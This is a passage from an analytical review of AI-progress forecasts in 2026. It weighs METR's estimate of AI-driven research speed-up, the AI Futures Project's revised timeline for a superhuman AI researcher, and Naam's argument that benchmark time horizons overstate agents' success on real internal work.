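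The index data can be interpreted in other ways. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but the unreleased models make this interpretation hard to defend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also matches the data well. A forecaster who counted the jump as part of the trend would project a one-time gain into the future.

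nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that began in 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced such models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's progress has doubled in speed only once.

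METR's lower estimate for all developers fits this explanation. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it claims that AI sustains the pace now. The cause matters for forecasts because a better training method could leave growth at a higher constant rate, while automation could keep raising that rate.

Cotra calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI assistance to double the pace of progress. Suppose training compute and algorithms each supply half the growth in effective compute, and growth in training compute stays the same. Algorithmic progress must then triple for the total to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally,

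research effort = √(labour × experimental compute)

so tripling research effort without more compute takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for other shares and a smaller AI contribution, Cotra puts the range at roughly four to nine. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more as ideas become harder to find, so Cotra suggests that current uplift may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

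Few forecasters had expected anything like this. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely and said that its author, if convinced of one, would radically shorten their timelines. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Data from OpenAI suggest a smaller effect. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI about tenfold after July, while the number of experiments per researcher hardly rose. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a clear gain too. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since AI could help researchers choose better experiments, and a shortage of chips could limit how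 many they run. Still, the data show that heavier use of AI is not by itself evidence of faster progress.

### The AI Futures Project's November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the project's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the earliest dates, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

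They interpret METR's figures as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If 80% of the gain in METR's measured pace is due to AI, the result is about the same, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

That makes the result surprising, but the measurement is also uncertain. The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.24 at the lower end of METR's range and 2.6 at the upper end. If the true figure is near the lower end, the old model needs much less correction.

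Lifland and colleagues used several methods to replace the August forecast. One extrapolates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Another keeps the old model but discards every simulated history in which AI's contribution does not match METR's estimate.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, filtered to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
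| Extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Filtering produces the earliest date because the simulations that reach a speed-up of 1.7 so soon tend to be extreme in other ways. In the typical simulation that passed this filter, AI matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the simulations that met both requirements than in most of those that passed the first filter.

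The methods do not independently confirm a 2027 date, since several depend on METR's assessment or on reports from Anthropic's own staff. Some also omit the further acceleration that automation might bring. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. They looked into why the old model failed but reached no firm answer.

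Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered separately when AI research will be automated and whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards, two questions that the revision combines. He made a strong update toward earlier automation, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. In the basic formula, the remaining distance was shorter and the growth rate higher. He made only a moderate update toward progress that keeps accelerating after automation.

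A twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes additional labour nearly useless, but a shortage could still limit progress later, when AI supplies far more labour but chips remain scarce. Davidson also thinks some algorithmic gains may appear only at larger training scales, which labour alone cannot provide. He was less confident than the AI Futures Project, and reasonably so, since much of the evidence on bottlenecks is still redacted.

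### Time horizons on real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time-horizon forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared the forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on how well agents complete tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the horizon that Epoch AI's index implies for the same models was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

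Another comparison gives even larger ratios. Naam infers an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. If the comparison of matching models uses the same internal horizons, the inferred horizon there is only six or seven hours, and about a factor of four in the larger ratios comes from comparing different models.

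The inferred horizons are also much longer than measured ones. 80,000 Hours reported that the best models had an 80% time horizon of about three hours in September, which is 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 20 times Google's nine minutes. The remaining factor of nine comes from converting a general index into time horizons, though METR may not have tested the newest models.

Much of the remaining difference could come from whose completion times are used to measure task length, since METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI uses times from researchers who know the company's systems, the same work would count as a much shorter task in its figures than in METR's. OpenAI's internal figures would then be a better guide to whether AI can replace an experienced employee, and METR's to whether it can replace a capable newcomer.

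Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the index may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and some tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead can explain little of the 33-fold gap, which is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the latest pace. Few people think Anthropic is that far ahead of OpenAI, though Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody can check this directly.

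Employees may give an agent tasks it cannot finish because it lacks access or because the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's logistic curve, this would make the 80% horizon four to six times shorter with no change in the agent's ability. If 20% were impossible, the agent would need to complete all the others, and the curve does not reach 100% at any task length.

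Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for forecasts than the gap's present size. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. But *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the November OpenAI report that supplied Naam's data, also states that in October agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Assuming the slope of METR's curve, that increase means the horizon doubled every 3.7 to 4.6 months, close to METR's trend. Both results could be right if agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, or if employees changed what they asked agents to do.

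If horizons on real work stay 15 times shorter than on benchmarks, every milestone arrives 3.9 doublings later, or about 14 months at the latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Slower growth has a much larger effect. Going from a 12-minute horizon to a month-long one at 80% success takes 9.7 doublings, which is 2.9 years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 5.7 years if it doubles every seven months.
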